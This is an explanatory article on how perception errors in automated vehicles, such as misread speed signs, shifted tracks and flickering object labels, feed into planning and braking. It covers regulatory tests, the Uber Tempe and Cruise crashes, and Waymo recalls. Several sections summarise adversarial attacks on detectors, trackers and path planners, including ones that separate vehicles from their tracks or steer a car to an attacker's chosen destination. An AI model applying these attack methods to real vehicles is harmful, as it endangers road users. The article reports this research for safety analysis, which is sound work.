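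The same memory makes false signs worse. Three of the cars stored a real sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, so a false sign projected for a second might also stay in memory long after the projection ended. The tests did not cover a car that reads the same sign first as 35 and then as 85, as happened with McAfee's tape, so it is unclear which reading the car would keep. It would use the reading from the last few metres if later readings replace earlier ones, and otherwise the first reading, made at long range, where the sign covers the fewest pixels.

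### Signs misread with no attacker

Most wrong readings happen without an attacker. In some of them, the network labels the sign correctly, but the system applies a limit meant for other vehicles to its own car. The 30 mph sign may be on a slip road beside the motorway, or it may be the round sticker that some lorries and coaches carry on the back to show their own limit, which looks like a road sign. A better classifier would make this mistake just as often. Tracking position helps rule out the stickers, because a sign that moves along with the traffic cannot be a road sign.

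This problem is worse with traffic lights, because a junction may have separate lights for each lane and only one of them governs the car. A traffic light is also little more than a coloured disc, so software can mistake other things for one, such as a low yellow moon for an amber light. The full moon spans about half a degree, the same as a 30-centimetre lens 33 metres away. Software could catch this error by checking either whether the disc appears to grow as the car approaches or whether a map shows a signal there.

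Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, has tested on real roads how accurately cars display speed limits. Its engineers drove three cars for more than three weeks and just over 4,500 miles. They scored each car on the share of the distance for which it displayed the correct limit and the share of limit changes it got right (Auto Express, *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*; Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*).

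| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the second score counts changes the car missed as well as ones it got wrong, and ignores delays of up to two seconds, so it is not a measure of misread pixels. Out-of-date maps also contribute to the errors. Thatcham's engineer said the Tesla did worst in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and also had trouble with LED signs. The Tesla was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW was wrong less often but by much more.

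All three cars sometimes displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, which do not exist on British roads. Some of these may have been correct readings of signs that did not apply to the car. Car parks and private sites put up their own 5 and 10 mph signs, and a coach from continental Europe may have a "100" on the back that refers to kilometres per hour. Checking each reading against a short list of legal limits would catch them all. Thatcham recommends such a filter because a car whose cruise control follows the displayed limit may brake or accelerate hard in response.

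### What the European rule asks for

The MG's 91.3% would be enough for approval. Under the European Commission's rule, a car must have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of a 400-kilometre drive, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban, non-urban and motorway. At least 15% of the drive is in the dark. In a separate test, the car passes at least three numbered signs that are not on its map and must display each limit within two seconds.

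A car can show the correct speed limit for most of a drive and still get many changes of limit wrong. If it gets five of 20 changes wrong on a 100-kilometre drive, and shows the wrong limit for 1.8 kilometres each time, it is correct for 91% of the distance but only 75% of the changes, almost exactly the MG's result. Long stretches of motorway with one constant limit raise the score by distance, while a village or a set of roadworks barely affects it, though people are often on foot there. Similarly, a distant pedestrian barely affects a score that counts pixels.

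The rule also leaves out many conditions that spoil images. It applies only to undamaged, uncovered signs that are in clear view for at least a second, without blinding sun and without fog, heavy rain or snow that affects visibility. A car must warn the driver when something blocks its camera, but not when the cause is temporary, such as glare. A car can therefore meet the standard and still be unreliable in low sun. However, the manufacturer must keep the system up to the standard for 14 years, which is unusual for software.

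Newer tests differ in how much of this they cover. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP rated the speed assistance of both the MG and the BMW's model range "adequate" after drives of about 60 miles, and is now moving to about 1,200 miles in at least three countries. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) specifies a straight, flat track in daylight and dry weather. If the car is heading towards the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. This test can confirm that a car reads a clean sign and warns its driver, but it would not reproduce most of the errors that Thatcham found.

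Speeding played a part in 29% of US road deaths in 2024, according to the same draft, and speed assistance has substantially reduced speeding in field trials. A system that gets one speed-limit change in ten wrong may still prevent more harm than it causes if drivers leave it on. Thatcham's engineers think many drivers turn it off because of the errors.

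## How a wrong label lasts from frame to frame

A car can store a speed-limit sign as a fixed point on the road, but a pedestrian moves, so the software has to update her position many times a second from boxes and labels that are sometimes wrong. Tracking software corrects many of these errors by checking each frame against earlier ones, but this check only catches errors that disagree with recent frames. An error that repeats, or that differs only slightly from the last frame, gets into the track and can stay there after the images return to normal.

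### How a track begins, moves and ends

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes tracking by detection, the most common method of following objects between frames. For each new frame, the tracker uses the position and speed stored in each object's track to predict where that object should appear. It then pairs these predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes so that the total overlap is as large as possible. Boxes that overlap too little stay unpaired.

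For each pair, the tracker then corrects the track. Call the distance from the predicted position to the detected one the gap. In simplified form, the correction is

new position = predicted position + *a* × gap

new speed = old speed + *b* × gap / time between frames

The Kalman filter, the standard tool for this step, calculates the weights *a* and *b* from settings for how noisy the detections are. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second and the camera takes 30 frames a second. The tracker predicts that she will move 5 centimetres between frames, but the new box is 8 centimetres from her last position, so the gap is 3 centimetres. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1, the tracker moves her by 6.5 centimetres and raises her speed to 1.59 metres per second. Because it corrects for only part of each gap, small random errors in the boxes mostly average out.

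An unpaired detection may be a new object or a mistake, so the tracker confirms a new track only after several hits. When a track goes unpaired, the object may have gone or the detector may have briefly missed it, so the tracker deletes the track only after several misses. Jia and colleagues' main settings, taken from earlier work, confirm a track after 0.2 seconds of hits and delete it after two seconds of misses, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. They note that deployed systems usually use lower numbers.

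At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 2.7 metres before the tracker confirms a track for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and 27 metres before the tracker deletes the track of an object that is no longer there.

### Misses that come in runs

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and a tracker deletes her track after ten misses in a row. If every frame is independent of the last, the chance that it misses her in ten given frames is

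0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

Now suppose that each miss makes the next one 90% likely, while the overall miss rate is still 5%. The chance becomes

0.05 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 1 in 50

At 30 frames a second, the tracker would lose a pedestrian who stayed in view about once in 11,000 years with the first detector and about once every 17 seconds with the second. Even with the longer limit of 60 misses, it would lose her about once an hour with the second detector. Both detectors would get the same score on a metric that averages over frames.

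In practice, errors are seldom independent from one frame to the next. Sensor noise changes with every frame, but mud on the lens, low sun or unusual clothing affects many frames in a row. In Guo and Song's recordings, lasting glare did far more harm than glare in a single frame. A detector that misses 10% of frames at random keeps track of an object better than one that misses 1% in long runs. The average error rate therefore understates the importance of persistent causes.

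As with remembered traffic signs, an attempt to hide an object can fail because the attack misses a single frame. If an attack removed the object's box in 98% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, it would succeed in 60 frames in a row only 30% of the time. Jia and colleagues knew of no attack that came close to 98%.

### A few bad frames can move a track

Moving a track takes far fewer frames than erasing one. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving straight ahead, and the tracker pairs boxes only if their intersection over union is at least 0.3. In one frame, the detector reports the car 0.9 metres to the left of its predicted position, and the two boxes still overlap enough to pair. With the weights from the earlier example, the track moves 0.45 metres left and gains a sideways speed of 2.7 metres per second. If the next frame is normal, the car's detected box still overlaps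 the track enough to pair with it, and the track moves back toward the car.

If the detector instead repeats the error, again placing the box 0.9 metres to the left of the prediction, the track's sideways speed doubles to 5.4 metres per second. In the third frame, the detector reports the car correctly, but the prediction is 1.17 metres from the real car and the overlap is only 0.21, so the tracker no longer pairs the car with its own track. The old track keeps moving left until it has accumulated enough misses, and the real car has no track until it has accumulated enough hits.

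Jia and colleagues produced this effect in 20 driving clips, selected from 100 random clips in a public collection. They used software to alter pixels in a small area on the back of one vehicle so that YOLOv3, a widely used detector, reported the vehicle's box slightly to one side. On average, two to three altered frames were enough to separate a vehicle from its track. With three frames the attack worked nearly every time, whereas hiding the vehicle for the same three frames worked at most 25% of the time. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting.

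In half of the clips, the target was a parked car whose track swung into the road, as if the car were cutting in. With the main settings, that false movement could last two seconds. In the other half, the track of a vehicle ahead moved off the road, and the real vehicle was missing from the tracker's output for 0.2 seconds. According to the paper, either situation could lead to a crash. The false cut-in seems more dangerous because it can last ten times as long. The tests used recorded video, so they don't show whether a car would have braked. Nobody printed the pattern and put it on a real vehicle.

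*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) later examined how such errors affect driving when cars share sensor data by radio and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker could shift another car's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame, for three frames. At 10 frames a second, a car whose box drifts half a metre sideways over three frames appears to be moving sideways at 2.5 metres per second. A straight-line prediction two seconds ahead then puts the car 5 metres to the side, in the next lane.

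In a closed-loop simulation, attacks that made an object appear to move towards the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. Attacks that hid an object's real approach raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 cases. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks because they check for large disagreements between cars. A new check on individual nearby objects detected 58% to 84%, but it also raised a false alarm in 5% of normal cases.

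Timing errors also show that inconsistent errors disrupt trackers more than constant ones. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed the camera and lidar data that a tracker received. When both arrived five frames late, the tracking score fell by only 1.4%, because the order of events was intact. When the delays varied at random, the score fell by 60.5%. The constant delay could still be dangerous on the road, since the planner would receive smooth, consistent tracks with outdated positions.

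### Newer trackers and longer attacks

Some newer trackers replace the separate matching step with a neural network that carries numbers from one frame to the next describing how each object looks and moves. This helps in crowds, where people often hide one another, but errors in those numbers also carry over. These networks can follow only a fixed number of objects, so false detections can take the places of real objects.

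Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, attacked five such trackers on videos of pedestrians. In a single illustrated example, they altered only frame 10. The tracker lost everyone in frame 11 and started no new tracks until frame 25, although all the frames in between were clean.

The results across whole datasets are more mixed. The study mainly uses HOTA, a score out of 100 that combines how well a tracker detects objects with how consistently it links them over time. In dense crowds, an older attack aimed at Kalman filters lowered the score of a tracker named MOTRv2 only from 59.6 to 58.3, while the new attack lowered it to 29.6. But another older attack, which floods the output with false objects, was about as effective, lowering the score to 29.3. The new attack also took about three seconds of computing per frame on a powerful graphics card, which is far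 too slow for a live camera.

The researchers also simulated the blur that sound waves cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser, and the coloured stripes that electromagnetic signals cause in its images. Applied for three frames at a time, these lowered the scores in dense crowds by 5 to 19 points. The researchers used software to choose the most harmful blur and stripes within realistic limits, so ordinary camera shake should do less damage.

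Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested whether the older, modular trackers could withstand a continuous attack. They altered 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps in a driving simulator, changing no colour value by more than 8 brightness steps. The HOTA scores of four trackers that used YOLOv3 fell from 53–56 to 15–17. With the newer YOLOv4, scores fell to 25–27. The filters and matching rules that absorb a brief error therefore gave little protection against a continuous one. Tracking was largely unaffected in the first few frames, while false objects were still rare.

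MOTA, a common tracking score, starts at 100% and subtracts misses, false objects and identity switches as a share of the real objects. In this study it fell as low as −772.6%, or nearly nine errors for every real object. That figure looks worse than it is, because most of the errors were small false boxes. When the researchers used one fixed pattern for every frame, the false objects were mainly labelled as birds or chairs, which software that follows vehicles would often discard.

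### When a new label breaks the track

A wrong label can damage a track even if the box is perfect, because a detection that appears exactly where the tracker predicts can still fail to match if its label has changed. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines two widely used open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Both use different tracker settings for different types of object, and both make a match less likely when the new label differs from the track's. This usually makes sense, because a car and a cyclist side by side should not exchange tracks.

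The researchers demonstrated this on a recorded drive by changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" directly, without altering any images. Their tracker, which treats the two classes separately, started a new track for the motorcycle. After half a second it deleted the car's track, along with the record of how the car had been moving. The new track was still too short for the prediction software to use, so the car had no predicted path even though it was in plain view. The result depends on the tracker (Apollo's, for example, only penalises a class mismatch), but a very similar failure had already contributed to a death.

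### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had recorded. The table combines the timelines from two NTSB reports, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

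| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
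| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The system detected her when she was more than 100 metres away and kept detecting her until the impact. It failed because of how it used the labels. To predict a path, the software combined an object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on its label. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no recorded movement. This is why three of the predictions in the table either change from "stationary" only after the label has stayed the same for a moment, or alternate with the label.

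The label "other" made this worse. It meant an unknown object, and because the software could not tell where such objects might be heading, it gave them no goal. It treated their current position as permanent and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The software therefore alternately treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a stationary object in another lane and as a vehicle driving along that lane, neither of which would have crossed in front of the car.

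Keeping the label steady might not have been enough. When "vehicle" or "bicycle" persisted for a few tenths of a second, the software predicted travel along the lane, which was also wrong. A continuous "pedestrian" label would have given it a better chance, because the software could then predict a crossing from the person's observed speed, even though it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not recognise pedestrians at all unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final analysis found that it could identify them elsewhere but did not anticipate that they would cross there.

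At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of a pedestrian it had classified as a stationary object. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass.

### From 1.2 seconds to impact

The car was now travelling at 43 miles per hour, or 19.2 metres per second. In 1.2 seconds at that speed it would cover

19.2 × 1.2 ≈ 23 metres

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. Even if the car had reached that rate instantly, it would have needed

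19.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres

So by the software's own limits, the crash was already unavoidable. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. This limit mattered more, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the time left. The table shows what different limits imply if braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 23 metres ahead.

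| Braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits at the time | 39 m | 34 mph |
| 7 m/s², reached instantly | 26 m | 15 mph |
| 0.92 g (9 m/s²), reached instantly | 20 m | Stops in time |

The last row uses the braking that Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road. It leaves less than 3 metres to spare. The car would cover that distance in under 0.15 seconds, so an ordinary braking delay could have used it up. Under Uber's limits, the car had to start braking about two seconds before impact. At that moment, the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

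The car did not brake for her. Whenever avoiding a collision required a manoeuvre beyond Uber's limits, the software delayed its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber added the delay because it feared that frequent false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

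After the pause, the software would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. In this crash, the pause ended and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour for a planned right turn.

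The record does not show why the labels kept changing. The system reported no sensor faults. In the NTSB's timeline, every label after the first came from lidar, although the software also used camera and radar data to classify objects. Neither document traces any label to bad pixels. The crash is therefore good evidence of how a wrong label spreads through tracking, prediction and braking, but not of how a camera image produces one.

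### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second pause before braking, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let the braking build up four times as fast. With no pause and the faster build-up, a car that began braking when it was 1.2 seconds from Herzberg would have hit her at about 22 miles per hour.

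Uber now left the Volvo's own emergency braking on during automated driving. It had previously switched the system off, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo simulated how the system would have performed in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. It began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is optimistic for a dark road.

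Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. The company reported that the software labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. Even under the old limits, the car would have needed only about 40 metres to stop. But the new software contained other changes too, and it recognised her as a pedestrian, which the old software never did. The result therefore does not show how much keeping her earlier positions would have helped if the labels had still been wrong.

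## What a vehicle does with a wrong label

When Uber's software labelled Elaine Herzberg "other", it predicted that she would stay where she was. Every label comes with assumptions about how an object will move, and these largely determine how much harm a wrong label can do.

### What a planner assumes about each class

Some assumptions are about movement. A pole will stay put, a cyclist will probably follow the lane, and a pedestrian can change direction within a step. Others are about right of way. For example, a car may pass a parked lorry but not a school bus with its red lights flashing.

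The planner also needs an estimate of how bad it would be to hit the object, because swerving into the next lane to miss a plastic bag is more dangerous than driving over it. Waymo's software gives objects a "damage score". Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) uses the term without defining it, but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. If the software labels a rock as a bag, the car may drive into it even if the software has the rock's position and speed exactly right.

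The same mistake can also be harmless. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, count a perception error as critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour, so mislabelling an obstacle isn't critical if the car still stops for it or steers round it.

### When to brake for something that may not be there

Suppose the probability that an object ahead is a real obstacle is *p*. If the car brakes and nothing is there, the cost is *C*_false, which covers discomfort, delay and the risk that someone runs into the back of the car. If the car drives on and the obstacle is real, the cost is *C*_miss. Assume for now that braking always prevents the crash and costs nothing extra when the obstacle is real. The average cost of each choice is then

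braking: (1 − *p*) × *C*_false

driving on: *p* × *C*_miss

Braking is cheaper when *p* × *C*_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever *p*, the probability that braking is needed, exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

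Acting on the most likely label is therefore unsafe. Suppose there is a 97% chance that an object is a plastic bag and a 3% chance that it is a crouching child. A planner that receives only the label "bag" drives on. If hitting a child counts as 1,000 units of harm and needless braking as 1, the expected harm is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 units for driving on and 0.97 for braking. With these figures, braking is the better choice whenever the chance of a child exceeds about 0.001. A detector can lose the same information earlier by discarding objects below a confidence cut-off. If confidence values were accurate, an object discarded at 0.19 would be at about 190 times the braking threshold.

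No usable car brakes hard at every 0.1% suspicion, partly because the rule needs a true probability and a network's confidence values are often too inaccurate to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. Needless braking can also do harm, as complaints about Tesla cars show, and the amount varies with the situation. With a lorry close behind, a miss might be only 100 times as harmful as needless braking, which raises the threshold to about 1%.

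The car also has more than two options. Suppose that easing off the accelerator does a tenth as much harm as braking hard if there is no obstacle, and halves the expected harm if there is one, saving 500 units. Easing off is then worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds 0.1/500.1, or 0.02%. If the object is still far away, the car can wait a few frames for a better view. The 0.1% threshold fully applies only at the last moment when braking would still work.

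### Testing the whole car instead of the detector

A perception error may never affect a car's movement, because a moving car soon gets another view of the same object. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (ICCV 2023) examined published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector and found that none made a complete driving system run the sign. A new attack designed for the paper, which accounted for the car's motion and the sign's apparent size at each distance, caused violations far more often. A high success rate against a detector is therefore weak evidence that an attack is dangerous, but a car that withstands an attack designed for a detector may still fail against one designed for the whole driving system.

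Closed-loop tests take a lot of computation if the simulator has to produce realistic camera images and lidar returns. Piazzoni and colleagues avoid this with a perception error model. The simulator has a list of every object's true position and class, and the model alters this list before the planner receives it. It might drop a pedestrian from some frames, shift a car by half a metre or change a label. The researchers fitted such models to the errors that Baidu's Apollo software made on nuScenes recordings, then compared a camera, a lidar and the two combined in three urban scenarios.

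They argue that a perception score alone cannot show whether a car is safe. One planner may handle false objects well but wrong labels badly, while another does the reverse. The method is also limited because errors copied from ordinary drives may not resemble those that perception makes just before a crash.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of these models start from objects that really exist, and so may not produce false ones. The paper's own simulator can add, delete or move vehicles in the list. In the test, a car without right of way had to find a gap between five vehicles travelling at up to 54 kilometres per hour on a one-way street. Collisions occurred in roughly 1% of the 8,695 runs without added errors and about 4% of the 9,661 runs with the error-adding software switched on. The table compares the odds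 of a collision for each type of error with the odds in the runs without added errors.

| Error added to the list | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| Everything in one part of the view missing | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.8 times |
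| Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Missing vehicles were the most dangerous, as expected, but false ones also more than doubled the odds of a collision. A false vehicle probably makes a safe gap look occupied, so the car moves into a worse one. A false object can therefore lead to a collision even when nobody is behind the car.

These averages depend heavily on the junction's layout. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no detectable effect. Adding or deleting the third vehicle in the line cut the odds by about three quarters. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no detectable difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

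Lasting errors did more harm than intermittent ones, multiplying the odds by 3.9 compared with 2.3. The real gap is probably larger, because each run testing lasting errors had a single chance, between 1% and 50%, of receiving an error, and more than four fifths of those runs received none. By a rough calculation, about one in five of the runs that did receive one ended in a collision.

The study also reports that added errors reduced the car's closest distance to another vehicle from 8.6 metres to 7.0 on average. This result is doubtful, because the distance shrank by 1.6 metres even when the probability of an error was 1%, and by 1.7 metres in the runs assigned a lasting error, although most of those runs had no such error. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision were no higher than normal at error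 probabilities of 1% and 5%, then rose steadily to 8.5 times normal at 50%. But they come from one junction and a deliberately simple planner.

### Attacks on planners that go straight to a path

An end-to-end planner may have no list of objects to corrupt, but it still has to choose between options. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) attacks four research planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. The gap between the top two scores works much like the margin between two labels.

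The attacker in these tests knows all the planner's weights and changes only the front camera's image, by at most 8 brightness steps. One attack disturbed the planner's internal description of the image as much as possible, and the other was designed specifically to make the planner choose an unsafe path. The table shows how often the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

| Planner | Unaltered images | Attack on the internal description | Attack on the path |
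|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

As in the stop-sign study, an attack designed around the car's behaviour had a large effect, but damaging perception in general had little. On GTRS-Dense, the general attack even lowered the collision rate.

The scenes were recordings in which no other road user reacted, so this was not a closed-loop test. The attack also took one to two seconds to compute per image, too slow for a live camera. The planners followed the highest-scoring path without a separate safety check, whereas Waymo's system checks each proposed path in another layer.

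A fixed patch, added by software to the vehicles in the images, was much less effective. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and the other planners' rates by 1 to 7 percentage points. A patch with a random pattern changed each rate by less than one percentage point, so covering part of a vehicle does not explain the effect.

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop attack in the CARLA driving simulator. A vehicle with a screen on its back drove in front of a car that steers mainly by camera. On 34 of 39 routes, the car ended up at a destination the attacker had chosen, while otherwise driving normally. The attacking vehicle has to stay in front, and the attacker needs access to the car's driving model or a similar one.

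This result suggests that a closed loop doesn't always protect the car. Each new view gives the car a chance to recover from an error, but it also gives an attacker who watches the car's response a chance to adjust. Crash statistics could also miss such an attack, because the car neither crashes nor breaks a traffic rule.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

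At 9:29 p.m. the woman entered a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at about 22 miles per hour, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. Times in the table are in seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the robotaxi, at 17.6 mph, is tracking both correctly |
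| −1.9 | By now the robotaxi's label and track for her have become intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software begins to brake and steer because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | By now the left front wheel has run over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
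| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and the car had to start braking by then to avoid her entirely. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

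The software had earlier predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 miles per hour. Exponent says that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline of 0.78 seconds, which came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, unless the software needed most of those 2.1 seconds to respond.

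After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, partly according to which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from the tracks of nearby objects just before contact. By then, the lidar detected almost nothing of the woman except a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car and the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. Its response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane.

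The car was already in that lane, so it had no need to move. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled in its stored map, and the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The car drove on at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath.

Two wrong labels contributed to the dragging, one describing an event and the other a line on a map. According to Exponent, the intermittent "pedestrian" label did not contribute, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a person. That default is much safer than Uber's treatment of "other", but it couldn't help when the software misjudged where the person was. Exponent found no sign of a sensor or computer fault. Technicians had recalibrated one of the car's cameras that morning, and tests confirmed the repair.

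The car had other evidence that something was wrong. Its left side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but neither labelled nor tracked them. Her resistance to the car's movement triggered the traction control 3.8 seconds after impact. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Exponent notes that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

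The braking rule also applies, in reverse, to this decision. If moving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when it is more than 99.9% certain that nobody is there. A few poor detections of one leg could not justify that certainty.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 of its driverless systems. It says the error could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and that new software would have kept the car still. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one every 10 to 100 weeks. The recall report also says the car "braked aggressively" before hitting the woman, but by Exponent's figures, braking had slowed it by only half a mile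 per hour when it hit her.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly over what the company had told officials. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before meetings with regulators on October 3. In those meetings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm did not find evidence that Cruise meant to mislead the officials. In its summary of the findings, Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and called its response to the crash deficient.

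### Wrong labels and wrong responses in Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall over flooded roads involves the clearest case of a vehicle responding wrongly to a correct label. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected possibly impassable flood water, slowed down, and drove in anyway. More accurate perception would not have helped, since the software had already identified the hazard. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

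Waymo's 2024 utility pole recall involved an empty car that hit a wooden pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo, this could happen when the software gave a low damage score to a pole in the car's intended path, the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and there was no other object nearby that the car would avoid. The wrong label was therefore the estimate of how harmful contact would be, whatever class the software had assigned to the pole. Waymo updated the software and the map in all 672 vehicles. A marked road edge can keep the car away from a pole even if the damage score is wrong again.

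Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 collisions with barriers such as gates and chains between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It attributes them to how the software detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". It doesn't give the cause of any single collision, so it is unclear which were failures of detection and which were failures of response. A chain across a driveway is thin enough to cover very few pixels, so the software could plausibly have missed one. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, all of which had received improved software by the end of 2024, more than four months before Waymo filed the report.

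In December 2025 Waymo also recalled its software because cars could drive past stopped school buses. In an incident in Atlanta that prompted a federal investigation, a car stopped and then drove around the bus. The stop suggests that the software had registered the bus as an obstacle, but it's unclear whether the software had also recognised the flashing lights and extended stop arm, which made it illegal to pass.

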